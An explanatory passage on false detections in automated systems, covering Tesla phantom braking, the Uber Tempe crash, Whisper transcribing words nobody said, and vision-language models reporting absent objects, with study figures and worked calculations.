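| Phantom vehicle | 2.23 |

Phantoms raised the accident rate from about 1 percent in ordinary runs to between 2 and 3 percent. They also cause harm differently at junctions than on motorways, because at a junction they lead the car to choose the wrong gap in traffic.

Delaying the car's information by about 0.29 seconds did not significantly change the odds of an accident, but a delay of 0.58 seconds tripled them, which bears directly on how long a car can safely wait. These figures depend heavily on the layout of the junction. Accidents were rarer than in the ordinary runs when the false or missing vehicle was third in line.

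### The Tesla investigation

From February 2022 to 29 June 2026, NHTSA investigated 695,000 Tesla Model 3s and Model Ys from the 2021 and 2022 model years. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which closed the case, records 99 complaints by the end of 2021 and 314 by the day the investigation opened. Tesla had 25,731 reports in its own files, some of which duplicated complaints to NHTSA.

In a typical complaint, the car was travelling at highway speed with no vehicle ahead in its lane and slowed by 10 to 20 miles per hour over one to three seconds. Losing 15 mph in two seconds is a deceleration of about 3.4 metres per second squared, which is firm braking but well short of an emergency stop. The braking happened only while the driver was using adaptive cruise control, including Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving. NHTSA treated this braking as separate from automatic emergency braking, which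 stays active whether or not cruise control is on.

Many drivers said the braking happened on sunny days with shadows on the road. In mid-2021 Tesla switched from combining radar and cameras to using cameras alone, and NHTSA found that some of the behaviour in Tesla's data coincided with the change. One plausible explanation, which goes further than NHTSA does, is that the software mistook shadows for objects and no longer had radar to check the cameras against.

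In *Information Request ID PE22-002-02* (2024), NHTSA told Tesla to list the target that the software had detected in each incident. It also asked for speeds and decelerations from 148 video clips that an earlier review had identified as false slowdowns. The closing document doesn't identify the targets, so outsiders can't tell how many of the Tesla cases came from misread signals, how many from learned expectations and how many from the rules for reacting.

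In February and March 2022, Tesla released software updates aimed at the problem. Incidents fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. NHTSA gave this decline as one reason for closing the case. It also noted that the cars stayed in their lanes, didn't come to a complete stop, and didn't slow enough to cause a collision with the vehicle behind. Drivers usually overrode the braking by pressing the accelerator. NHTSA identified no crashes but said that it was not ruling out a defect by closing the case.

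Reports fell sharply, and the updates probably helped. How much they helped is unclear, because complaints also followed publicity. NHTSA observed that complaints coincided with a recall, news coverage and the opening of the investigation. Some owners may also have got used to the braking and stopped reporting it. The new Model Y whose owner reported hard braking on a residential street in December 2025 was too recent to be covered by the investigation.

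False alarms can do more harm than this. By April 2024 NHTSA had received 1,294 complaints about unprompted emergency braking in Honda CR-Vs and Accords, roughly as many as for the Teslas. Of the Honda complaints, 31 alleged a crash and 50 alleged an injury. In January 2025 the agency opened another such investigation, covering about 295,000 Honda Insights and Passports (NHTSA, *ODI Resume*, 2025).

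### The Uber crash in Tempe

Uber made its self-driving test cars wait before braking hard, to try to prevent false alarms. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of these cars struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency, but was streaming a television show on her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the US, used the car's records to reconstruct what the software had done.

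The sensors picked up the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph. The software then kept changing its label for her:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
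| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the software changed her label, it discarded the record of where she had been, and with it the evidence that she was walking across the road. It instead assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would travel along the lane and that an unknown object would stay put. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* adds that the design did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. So here an expectation did override the evidence, but engineers had written it into the software, and it led to a miss instead of a false alarm.

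At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software registered an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation requiring unusually hard or sudden braking. This started a one-second pause that Uber called "action suppression". During the pause, the software held back the brakes while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, unless the operator took over first. Uber told investigators that it had added the pause because false alarms might otherwise cause extreme manoeuvres. When the pause ended, 0.2 seconds were left. The software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, because Uber's design didn't allow full braking that would only make a crash less severe. The car hit the woman at about 39 mph.

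By a rough estimate from the NTSB's figures, removing the pause alone would have made only a modest difference. The car was about 22 metres from the point of impact 1.2 seconds before the crash, travelling at 43 mph. Uber limited the braking to 7 metres per second squared and restricted how quickly it could build up. If the car had started braking at once within both limits, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph. With the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash, the speed would have been about 23 mph, which is far more survivable.

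The software lost much more time in the 4.4 seconds between detecting the woman and predicting that she would be in the car's path. Waiting for better evidence adds little risk when an object is five seconds away, but the pause started only once the situation had become an emergency. After the crash, Uber removed the pause and made the software keep an object's history when its label changed. When the company ran the recorded sensor data through a later version of the software, the simulated car began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact.

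Uber also reported that removing the pause had not led to more false alarms. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since the company was then testing at no more than 25 mph and had changed many other things. Its original worry was reasonable, because its test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the Uber car. The NTSB doesn't say how many of those 25 followed unnecessary braking.

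### What the threshold should have been

Under the threshold rule, a car should brake when the probability of a real hazard exceeds C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss), where C_FA is the cost of a false alarm and C_miss is the cost of a miss. Neither Tesla nor Uber has published its values for these costs, so this example uses invented values of 1 for a harmless slowdown and 1,000 for hitting something at speed.

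For a Tesla on an empty motorway, the threshold is 1 / 1,001, or about 0.1 percent. If a shadow has a 1 percent chance of being a real obstacle, the car should slow down, even though it will be wrong 99 times in 100. With a lorry close behind, the same slowdown might cause a crash. If that raises the average C_FA to 50, the threshold becomes 50 / 1,050, or about 4.8 percent, and the car should not slow down for the same shadow. NHTSA's reasons for closing the case imply that C_FA was low. That makes the false braking easier to tolerate, but it doesn't show that Tesla's software estimated the probabilities well.

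For Uber, the average harm from a miss depended on the person behind the wheel. Suppose a crash counts as 1,000 units of harm and a false emergency stop counts as 10, because an emergency stop is more violent than a slowdown. If an attentive operator prevents 99 out of 100 crashes that the software would otherwise allow, a miss causes 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 units of harm on average, and the threshold for braking is 10 / (10 + 10), or 50 percent. If the operator is looking at a phone and prevents none, the threshold drops to 10 / (10 + 1,000), or about 1 percent.

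Uber's pause before braking made sense only if the operator was attentive, but the software didn't check for this. It also didn't alert the operator until a second after the pause began, 0.2 seconds before impact.

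## Speech recognisers that write words nobody said

Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022, can produce a sentence from silent audio, whereas the false objects that make cars brake often begin with a real signal, such as a reflected laser pulse. Whisper is still very widely used. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) reported about 4.6 million downloads a month for its large-v3 version, roughly eight times as many as for its nearest open rival.

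### What word error rate leaves out

Researchers usually score speech recognisers by word error rate. They line up the transcript with a correct one and count the substitutions S (wrong words), deletions D (missing words) and insertions I (extra words). If the speaker said N words, then

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which someone retells a story about a cat stuck in a tree. Whisper transcribed all 20 words of one sentence correctly, then added "That's my daughter." The three added words give an error rate of 15 percent. Three misheard words, such as "latter" for "ladder", would give the same rate. A reader could probably work out what the speaker meant despite those errors, but could not tell from the transcript that the daughter was invented.

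Averaging also makes invented words harder to detect. If a recogniser transcribes 1,000 sentences of 20 words and adds ten invented words to each of ten sentences, its word error rate rises by only 100 / 20,000, or half a percentage point. The insertion rate, I / N, is more specific, but Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* that it also counts harmless extras, such as a stutter that the recogniser repeats too many times.

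On a silent recording N is zero, so both rates are undefined. Studies that test recognisers on silence and noise instead report the share of recordings that produce any text.

### How Whisper chooses its words

Older designs depend more directly on the sound. One of them, CTC, divides the recording into short slices and outputs a piece of a word or a blank for each slice, regardless of what it has already written. It would invent a sentence only if a long run of slices each happened to resemble the right piece, so its insertions tend to be short and to correspond to some noise in the recording. It can also easily write nothing, because a blank is the normal output for a slice without speech.

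Whisper's encoder processes up to 30 seconds of sound, and its decoder then writes the transcript one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The probability of each token w depends on the audio and on all the tokens before it:

P(transcript | audio) = P(w_1 | audio) × P(w_2 | audio, w_1) × P(w_3 | audio, w_1, w_2) × ...

*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022), which introduced Whisper, describes the decoder as an "audio-conditional language model". Its use of earlier words helps when the sound is unclear. For example, a muffled word after "once upon a" is almost certainly "time". But it also makes "watching" likely after "thanks for", even if the recording contains only music.

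Invented text can also lead to more invented text. In one of Koenecke and colleagues' recordings, a speaker describes Cinderella arriving at the ball, and Whisper adds "And she's wearing a pretty dress. And she's wearing a pretty". When a recording is longer than 30 seconds, Whisper can use its transcript of one stretch as context for the next, so a false sentence can affect what follows.

In *Calm-Whisper*, Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025) ran Whisper large-v3 and a CTC recogniser on UrbanSound8K, a collection of 8,732 short clips of city noises such as jackhammers and idling engines. Whisper produced text for 99.97 percent of the clips, and the CTC recogniser did so for 13.52 percent. The two recognisers were also trained on different data, so the difference in design may not explain the whole gap.

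### What web captions teach

Radford and colleagues trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts from the internet. They cut the audio into 30-second segments and paired each with its part of the transcript. They kept some segments without speech and trained the decoder to output a no-speech token for them.

Web transcripts often don't match the audio. When Radford and colleagues inspected the sources on which an early model made the most errors, they found many partial or misaligned transcripts, and they removed the poor sources they identified. With so much data, they are unlikely to have found them all. If a caption appears a few seconds late, or someone has put a credit over the closing music, the training example pairs audio that contains no speech with a fluent sentence.

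During development, Whisper also wrote plausible speaker names that were almost always wrong. Many of the web transcripts it was trained on included the speaker's name, which the audio rarely reveals. Radford and colleagues stopped this with some extra training on transcripts without names. The errors closely resemble a language model's confabulations, since training had taught Whisper to guess at facts that its input didn't determine.

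The invented phrases also suggest captions as a source. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) ran Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 clips of noise, silence and other sounds without speech. It wrote words for 40.3 percent of them. "Thank you" made up about a quarter of the invented transcripts and "thanks for watching" another tenth. Others were subtitle credits. *MOSEL* (2024), a collection of speech data for European languages, reports that Whisper sometimes transcribes entire segments as just "thank you" in Czech or Lithuanian.

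These phrases have two possible explanations. Closing music may have been good evidence for "thanks for watching" in the training data, in which case Whisper learned a false link between sound and text, much as an image classifier does from wrong labels. Alternatively, the decoder may fall back on its prior and produce common phrases whenever the audio gives little evidence of the words.

Barański and colleagues' next experiment favours the second explanation. They took 200 of the sounds and cut or repeated them to set lengths. Whisper wrote words for 52.1 percent of the one-second versions, 11.6 percent of the ten-second versions and 62.3 percent of the 30-second versions. The same sound often produced different text at different lengths. At one and 30 seconds, about 84 percent of the invented text was among the 30 most common phrases. The sound therefore had little influence on the wording,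 although recordings of barking dogs tended to produce "woof".

### Two filters and confident mistakes

Whisper's software has two checks meant to catch invented text. The no-speech probability is the probability the decoder assigns to the no-speech token, and the average log-probability is the mean natural logarithm of the probabilities it assigned to the tokens it wrote. The software discards the text only if the no-speech probability is above 0.6 and the average log-probability is below −1. The second condition means that the decoder gave a typical token a probability of less than about 37 percent (e^(−1) ≈ 0.37).

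Suppose the recording is of an engine, and the decoder assigns a probability of 90 percent to there being no speech. It still writes "thank you", with a probability of 80 percent for "thank" and 95 percent for "you". The average log-probability is (ln 0.80 + ln 0.95) / 2, or about −0.14. This is well above −1, so the software keeps the text.

Radford and colleagues combined the two checks because the no-speech probability was not reliable enough alone. The combination keeps real speech that Whisper misclassifies as silence. But the average log-probability only measures confidence in the wording, which can be high for an easily predicted phrase like "thank you" even when nobody said it.

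Some users don't have these checks at all. Zolkepli notes that vLLM, software that many companies use to run models, offers neither setting.

### Invented text in real conversations

The problem is much rarer in recordings that contain a lot of speech, as most do. Koenecke and colleagues took 13,140 short segments from interviews with people who have aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and with a control group. They ran the segments through Whisper twice, in April and May 2023, and checked by hand where the two transcripts differed. They found invented text in 1.4 percent of the segments. This is probably an undercount, because the method misses any invention that was the same both times.

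Koenecke and colleagues judged that 38 percent of the transcripts with invented text contained something harmful. The harmful text included descriptions of violence, made-up names, relationships and illnesses, and messages that thanked viewers or directed readers to websites. In one transcript, a speaker mentions having had a virus, and Whisper adds that the speaker took "hyperactivated antibiotics". Such an addition could mislead a doctor, and Mei and colleagues cite reporting that a medical tool built on Whisper had transcribed more than seven million visits.

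Whisper invented text in 1.7 percent of the segments from people with aphasia and 1.2 percent of those from the control group. Koenecke and colleagues suspected pauses, which took up 41 percent of the recording time for speakers with aphasia and 15 percent for the control group. But within each group, the segments with invented text had only slightly more silence than the rest (42.4 against 40.6 percent for speakers with aphasia). Barański and colleagues provide stronger evidence that gaps in speech can cause inventions. They added noise before or after the speech in 80 recordings that Whisper had transcribed correctly. One second of noise led to detectable loops or stock phrases in 0.3 percent of cases, ten seconds in 11.9 percent and 30 seconds in 44.5 percent.

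When Koenecke and colleagues reran the 187 affected segments in December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, only 12 still produced invented text. They found none in the output of five competing services and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. The comparison was somewhat unfair to Whisper, because they had chosen segments on which it had already failed. Mei and colleagues compared the services more fairly, using longer segments and transcripts from October 2023. They confirmed 56 cases of invented text from Whisper, 53 of them for speakers with aphasia, and again found none from the other services.

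Recognisers from companies other than OpenAI also have this problem. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a study of whispered speech, tested newer recognisers on noise recordings that should have produced no text. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each produced text for 25.2 percent of these recordings, and FunASR did so for 29.3 percent.

### Whether the fault is in the encoder or the decoder

An invented transcript could originate in Whisper's encoder, which processes the audio, or in its decoder, which writes the text. The encoder might turn the sound of a jackhammer into numbers like those it produces for speech, leaving the decoder with a bad description of the audio. Or the encoder might represent the noise well enough and the decoder might write a sentence anyway.

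As Radford and colleagues made Whisper larger, it confused similar-sounding words less often, but it still got stuck in loops and sometimes produced transcripts unrelated to the audio. They suspected that these remaining errors came from how the model generates text.

Wang and colleagues looked for the fault in the decoder's self-attention heads, components that gather information from the tokens written so far. Large-v3's decoder has 32 layers with 20 heads each. Switching off heads 1, 6 and 11 in every layer cut the share of UrbanSound8K clips for which the model wrote text from 99.97 to 24.10 percent. It also raised the word error rate on the cleaner half of the test from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, from 2.12 to 3.57 percent.

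Wang and colleagues then switched the heads back on and retrained only those, using 105 hours of noise and music with empty transcripts. This lowered the share to 15.51 percent, with a word error rate of 2.19 percent. Retraining the whole decoder on the same material almost eliminated invented text but raised the word error rate to 100 percent, which made Whisper useless for speech. The paper refers to three "crazy heads", but the method changes 96 heads, because the paper counts heads with the same number in different layers as one. Those heads have no special connection to each other.

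Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, worked on Whisper's encoder. They grouped clips without speech by whether Whisper's filters accepted or rejected the resulting text, and trained a simple classifier on the encoder's activity to tell the two groups apart. Given one new clip from each group, the classifier identified which was which about 77 percent of the time on average, and it did better with activity from deeper layers.

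Next they tried steering, which means changing a model's internal activity while it runs. Shifting the encoder's activity towards the average for rejected clips only reduced the rate of invented transcripts in large-v3 from 86.88 to 82.37 percent. They had more success with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks the activity into separate features and is also used on models of images and text. Adjusting the ten features most closely linked to invented text, at two layers, cut the rate to 27.33 percent.

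The word error rate on the cleaner English audiobooks rose from 2.11 to 3.70 percent. On Chinese speech, the character error rate rose from about 10 percent to between 60 and 66 percent. Some of this increase came from the autoencoder itself, which had probably not seen Chinese speech in training. Passing the activity through it without steering doubled the error rate.

These results don't show that the encoder is at fault. Aparin and colleagues ran Whisper without randomness, so the same encoder output always led to the same text, and anything in the sound that determined whether the decoder wrote a sentence had to be present in the encoder's output. Changing that output could also stop the invented text even if the decoder were at fault. In one test on Whisper small, steering the first encoder layer cut invented transcripts to under 1 percent but raised the word error rate above 100 percent,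 so the steering had evidently just broken the encoder.

**Changing the decoder.** Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, left the encoder alone. Using 1,200 clips of everyday sounds, they compared the decoder's activity when Whisper invented text with its activity when Whisper correctly returned nothing. They found the few directions in which the two differed most (four in large-v3) and removed the activity along those directions at one layer:

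h' = h − α (h Bᵀ) B

Here h is the original activity, each row of B is one of the directions, and α is the strength of the edit. At α = 1, the edit removes everything along those directions. This raises the no-speech probability, so Whisper's own filter discards more of the text.

The average rate of invented transcripts fell from 31.31 to 2.44 percent. But with the edit always on, large-v3 classified 10.5 percent of the cleaner audiobook clips as silence, up from 0.04 percent. Another version applies the edit only when the no-speech probability is already at least 5 percent. This lowered the average rate of invented transcripts to 3.74 percent, and 2.86 percent of the same audiobook clips were classified as silence.

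Lowering the no-speech threshold achieves part of this improvement without editing the decoder. With Whisper medium, lowering it from 0.6 to 0.4 cut invented transcripts from 29.49 to 13.08 percent while still rejecting under 1 percent of speech. The gentler edit at the original threshold cut them to 5.09 percent but rejected 7.03 percent of speech.

### Why the starting figures differ

The starting rates of 86.88 and 31.31 percent measure different things. Aparin and colleagues' figure is for large-v3 on 26,963 clips. Around 1,100 of these have labels that mention speech, music or human sounds, so some of the text the model produced may have been correct. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala averaged three sizes of Whisper over three sound collections, and the smaller models usually produced false text less often. For large-v3 alone, their average fell from about 47 percent to under 1 percent.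 They report 21.35 percent for both the small model and large-v3 on one collection, which may be a copying error.

The studies also count differently, as their results for large-v3 on UrbanSound8K show:

| Study | A clip counts as invented text if | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Whisper writes anything | 99.97% | 15.51% |
| Aparin and colleagues | It passes either of the two filters | 95.98% | 19.88% |
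| Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | It passes the no-speech filter | 76.08% | 2.74% (gentler edit) |

If Aparin and colleagues otherwise ran Whisper in the same way as Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, the gap between their starting figures means that for about 20 percent of the clips, the no-speech probability was high enough to reject the text, but Whisper's confidence in the text was too high for its usual combination of filters to discard it. The final figures don't show which method is best, because the bottom row uses the most lenient count.

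### What the two experiments imply together

The decoder gets all its information about the sound from the encoder. With the gentler edit, which left the encoder unchanged, large-v3 rejected more than 97 percent of the city noises and accepted more than 97 percent of the cleaner audiobook speech. The encoder's output must therefore already have contained enough information to tell most of these recordings apart. Wang and colleagues' retrained heads support the same conclusion, since that retraining also left the encoder unchanged. When the recording is clearly noise, the false words seem to come mainly from the decoder's text generation.

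Aparin and colleagues' results are compatible with this. The encoder's output affects which noises make the decoder invent text, so changing that output can also prevent invented text.

An audiobook is easy to tell from a jackhammer, however. Halting or faint speech is harder to tell from noise, and neither experiment tested it. In *From Text Metrics to Model Internals*, Jasiński, Barański and colleagues (2026) found that a classifier using the decoder's activity detected invented text better than methods that examined only the transcript. The decoder's activity therefore tracks the error in real speech too, but they didn't change the activity to see whether the error went away.

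Zolkepli's training experiments show how a recogniser can invent less text without getting better at telling speech from noise. One Malay version of Whisper, whose developers had added recordings without speech to its training data, wrote words for only 16.7 percent of silent clips, compared with 61.9 percent for large-v3. But it also recovered only 41.1 percent of phrases such as "thank you for watching" when people actually said them, compared with 69.8 percent for large-v3. The model had become less likely to write anything, just as a car with a higher braking threshold is less likely to brake. Another possible fix is to put a separate speech detector in front of Whisper.

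To teach Whisper to distinguish speech from its absence, Zolkepli trained it on recordings without speech and on synthetic voices saying the phrases it tends to invent. Across 33 pairs of training runs, adding the spoken phrases reduced invented words on real recordings without voices in 31 pairs and improved the recovery of spoken phrases in 32. The version that Zolkepli rates best recovered 82.7 percent of the spoken phrases and wrote words for 2.4 percent of silent clips, but it also wrote words for 47.8 percent of the real recordings without voices. It belongs to one of the two pairs in which adding the spoken phrases did not reduce invented words on those recordings. Its counterpart trained without the phrases wrote words for 15.0 percent of them, but recovered 51.1 percent of the spoken phrases.

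## Image-describing models that report absent objects

OpenAI trained Whisper's encoder and decoder together, so it is hard to say what either would do alone. The parts of a vision-language model are easier to study separately because developers usually start with two pretrained networks, an image encoder (often CLIP) and a language model. Researchers can test the encoder by itself, replace either part, or remove the image and see what the language model writes without it.

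The encoder cuts the picture into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard design, in which a small trained network called a projector converts these lists into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the converted patches together with the question and writes its answer one token at a time. Llama 3.2 Vision instead has extra layers inside the language model that draw on the encoder's output.

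Suppose an image-describing model reports a dog in a photograph of a park bench with a lead on it. The encoder may have represented a brown bag as a dog, and the language model may have repeated the error. Or the encoder's output may show no dog, and the language model may have added one because dogs and leads appear together in text. Both errors produce the same false sentence. The encoder could also have learned to associate dogs with leads, just as bicycle detectors with no language model learned to associate bicycles with wheels, so such an association doesn't have to come from language.

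### Counting false reports

Most studies measure this error with POPE, a set of yes/no questions such as "Is there a dog in the image?" According to *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025), POPE uses 500 photographs from MSCOCO, a collection whose annotators were supposed to mark every object of 80 kinds. Each photograph has three questions about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. The absent objects are random in one version of POPE, the most common objects in a second, and objects that often appear alongside the ones in the picture in a third, "adversarial" version.

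InternVL2.5-26B, one of the models that Neuhaus and Hein tested, wrongly answered "yes" to 60 of the 1,500 random questions about absent objects, 229 of the popular ones and 361 of the adversarial ones. The model is far more likely to report an absent object if it would fit the scene. Bad labels can't explain the whole increase, because only about 142 (9.5 percent) of the adversarial "no" labels were wrong or debatable.

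The "yes" labels are worse. Two people rechecked them and found 9.3 percent wrong and another 13.8 percent debatable. One photograph labelled "motorcycle" showed a scooter. After Neuhaus and Hein corrected the labels, the number of false reports on the random version nearly doubled for most models, which had been marked correct for repeating the annotators' mistakes. InternVL2.5-26B fell from first place to tenth of 17 on POPE's main score.

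In *DASH*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) searched the web for pictures that reliably cause false reports. For each of 380 objects, a language model wrote 50 descriptions of scenes that might suggest the object without containing it. In a second version of the search, they used an image generator and adjusted its pictures until the model under test reported the object but a separate object detector did not. They then retrieved similar real photographs from a collection of billions, kept those that produced the same disagreement, and searched for images similar to each one to check that the error recurred.

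For three models, this produced about 950,000 pictures in 19,000 clusters. Some clusters make obvious sense. PaliGemma, a small model from Google, reported ptarmigans on empty mountainsides where the birds might live. It also reported leopards in pictures of beads, perhaps because some beads have a leopard pattern. People checked a sample of the pictures and found that 5.2 percent did contain the object and 7.8 percent were debatable. For PaliGemma's supposed false reports on POPE, the figures were 25.5 and 22.6 percent.

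Augustin and colleagues also made a smaller benchmark from 1,341 of the pictures, all checked by hand, and a similar number of pictures that contain the object. A newer version of PaliGemma correctly said "no" to 97.3 percent of POPE's questions about absent objects, but to only 40.9 percent of those in the new benchmark. The pictures without the object were chosen because they had fooled other models, so the second figure is weak evidence of how often the error occurs in ordinary use. But it shows that a model can score well on POPE and still fail consistently on other pictures.

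### Answers without a picture

In *NoLan*, Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave the widely studied open model LLaVA-1.5 a picture of Snow White with six dwarfs. It answered that there were seven, and gave the same answer when they removed the picture. Evidently the language model could produce the error from what it had learned of the story, without the picture.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested this on a larger scale with 200 questions about pictures that they never supplied, such as which type of fracture an X-ray showed. The leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described details of the missing pictures more than 60 percent of the time on average. Asadi and colleagues call these descriptions mirages. When they asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses based on missing medical images, it named diseases more often than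 it said "normal" or declined.

On six standard benchmarks, four leading models kept 70 to 80 percent of their usual accuracy without the pictures. Guessing accounts for some of this, because many of the questions are multiple choice. But GPT-5.1 did worse when it was told the picture was missing and asked to guess than when it wasn't told. A model seems to behave differently when it proceeds as though it had a picture, though Asadi and colleagues didn't examine what happens inside the model.

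Training may explain why models answer at all. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, compare the best possible model with the best one that ignores pictures. If Q is the question, V the picture and A the answer, the gap between their average training losses is

H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

The average loss from ignoring the picture is the uncertainty about the answer given only the question, minus the uncertainty that remains once the picture is also known. Suppose 95 percent of the bananas in the training pictures are yellow and the rest are green. A model that ignores the picture when asked about a banana's colour loses only 0.29 bits per question, compared with 1 bit for a yes/no question with evenly balanced answers. Ordinary training also contains no blank or mismatched pictures, so it never rewards a model for declining to answer.

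Ahmed and colleagues asked ten open models 1,000 questions with the right picture, a blank one, a wrong picture of the same type and an unrelated picture. With the three unsuitable pictures, the models answered as though the picture supported the question (a "mirage") in 45 to 88 percent of cases. These rates are probably too high, because in a check, human labelers agreed with the automatic judge on only about 60 percent of the answers it had counted as mirages.

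Qwen2.5-VL-7B's output still depends on the picture. The model produced a mirage for 73.9 percent of the blank pictures, 37.5 percent of the wrong pictures of the same type and 23.7 percent of the unrelated ones. These rates would be about the same if the picture had no effect. The overall rate fell with model size, from 45.0 percent at 7 billion parameters to 28.1 percent at 72 billion.

Additional training on only suitable pictures raised the smaller model's mirage rate from 44.7 to 96.4 percent. When the training also included unsuitable pictures with refusals as the correct answers, the rate fell to 6.1 percent, but the model declined to answer 22.2 percent of the questions that had a suitable picture. Training Whisper on silence had a similar drawback.

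### Whether the encoder already has the right answer

A model that describes a picture it was never given may make a different kind of mistake when it does have one. Ren and colleagues took the questions that LLaVA-1.5 had answered wrongly in the random version of POPE and tested its encoder, CLIP, on them alone, measuring how well each picture matched a phrase such as "A photo of a dog". CLIP was right 83.01 percent of the time, and they concluded that the errors came mainly from the language model's expectations.

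Their other figures undermine this conclusion for absent objects. CLIP said "yes" for 98.33 percent of the objects that were present, and 83.71 percent of its "yes" answers were correct. Let m be the share of LLaVA's errors that were misses, meaning objects that were present but that it said were absent. CLIP then wrongly said "no" in 0.0167m of all cases and wrongly said "yes" in 0.1913m, so

1 − 0.0167m − 0.1913m = 0.8301

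This gives m ≈ 0.82, meaning that about 82 percent of LLaVA's errors were misses. A program that always said "yes" would therefore have scored 82 percent on the questions LLaVA got wrong. LLaVA's image encoder, CLIP, also failed on most of the remaining questions, where LLaVA had reported an absent object. It correctly said "no" only about 15 percent of the time.

Matching a picture to a phrase is a crude way to read an encoder's output, so errors on that test don't prove that the encoder caused the false reports. *A Comprehensive Analysis for Visual Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that CLIP alone scored 83.33 percent on the random version of POPE, while LLaVA, which gets its visual information from CLIP, scored 91.33 percent. CLIP's output must therefore contain information that the matching test misses.

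A probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's internal activity, can find more of that information. *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* (2025) used probes inside the language model to detect whether an object had been masked out of a picture, with more than 95 percent accuracy. The paper attributes the failure to use this information to the final layer, which turns internal activity into words. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, likewise found that the evidence for the right answer was readable in the middle layers of three models but had little effect on the output until the last few layers. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes a similar pattern in models that process speech, where probes can recover information about the voice while the answer follows the transcript.

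A successful probe shows only that a classifier trained to find the information can do so. The information may also be less specific than the question requires. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) examined 83 cases in which altering the picture barely changed Qwen3-VL's answer. Probes on the encoders of six models still distinguished the altered pictures from the originals 72 to 79 percent of the time, but detecting that a picture has changed is easier than identifying what it shows.

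In *Causal Decoding for Hallucination-Resistant Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), LLaVA described a bench in a picture of a skateboarder, though the picture contained no bench. A probe had already indicated a bench at some of the positions that held image patches. This single example suggests that the mistake can begin before the model writes anything.

### Disabling parts of the network

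Probes can't show what causes an error, so some researchers switch off parts of the model. In *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026) did this for errors caused by misleading requests. They tested three models, each with about 7 billion parameters, on pictures whose objects the model could count correctly. Their requests overstated the number of objects by one to five, such as "Describe the 4 waterlilies in the image" for a picture of three.

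With two to four objects in the picture, the models accepted the false number in roughly 20 to 40 percent of cases. With more than four, they accepted it in up to 80 or 90 percent. One model described 59 cats in a picture of nine. The models were less confident of their original count when there were more objects, which fits the idea that weak evidence is easier to override.

Rudman and colleagues then looked for the attention heads responsible. They replaced each head's output with its average, which removes the head's information about the current input, and ranked the heads by how often this restored the true number. They disabled the top three together in Qwen2-VL and the top ten in each of the other models.

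| | LLaVA-OneVision | Qwen2-VL | Janus-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the false number, before | 42.6% | 56.5% | 64.1% |
| With random heads disabled | 37.8% | 54.6% | 58.3% |
| With the chosen heads disabled | 1.4% | 3.2% | 10.2% |
| Gives the true number, before | 45.7% | 37.7% | 30.5% |
| With the chosen heads disabled | 77.8% | 70.7% | 70.9% |

Ordinary counting stayed about the same in Qwen2-VL and Janus-Pro and improved by 4 percentage points in LLaVA-OneVision. Disabling the same heads also reduced colour errors, such as describing a yellow banana as purple because the request described it that way. The rate of these errors fell from 99 to 5 percent in LLaVA-OneVision but only from 85 to 45 percent in Janus-Pro. The researchers had chosen the heads using counting alone, so the colour test is good evidence that the heads copy more than numbers.

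Many of the heads are in the first layers of the language model. LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL share five of their top ten heads. They have different image encoders but are built on the same language model, which strongly suggests that the copying comes from the language model. But the change affected the models differently. Janus-Pro became less likely to write the number as a digit, as the request did, while Qwen2-VL became more likely to do so when it gave the true number.

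POPE accuracy stayed at 89.3 percent for LLaVA-OneVision and rose by one point for each of the other models. The heads that copy a false number from the request therefore don't seem to cause many of the ordinary false reports. Copying also differs from a prior overriding the evidence, because the false number comes from the current input rather than from training.

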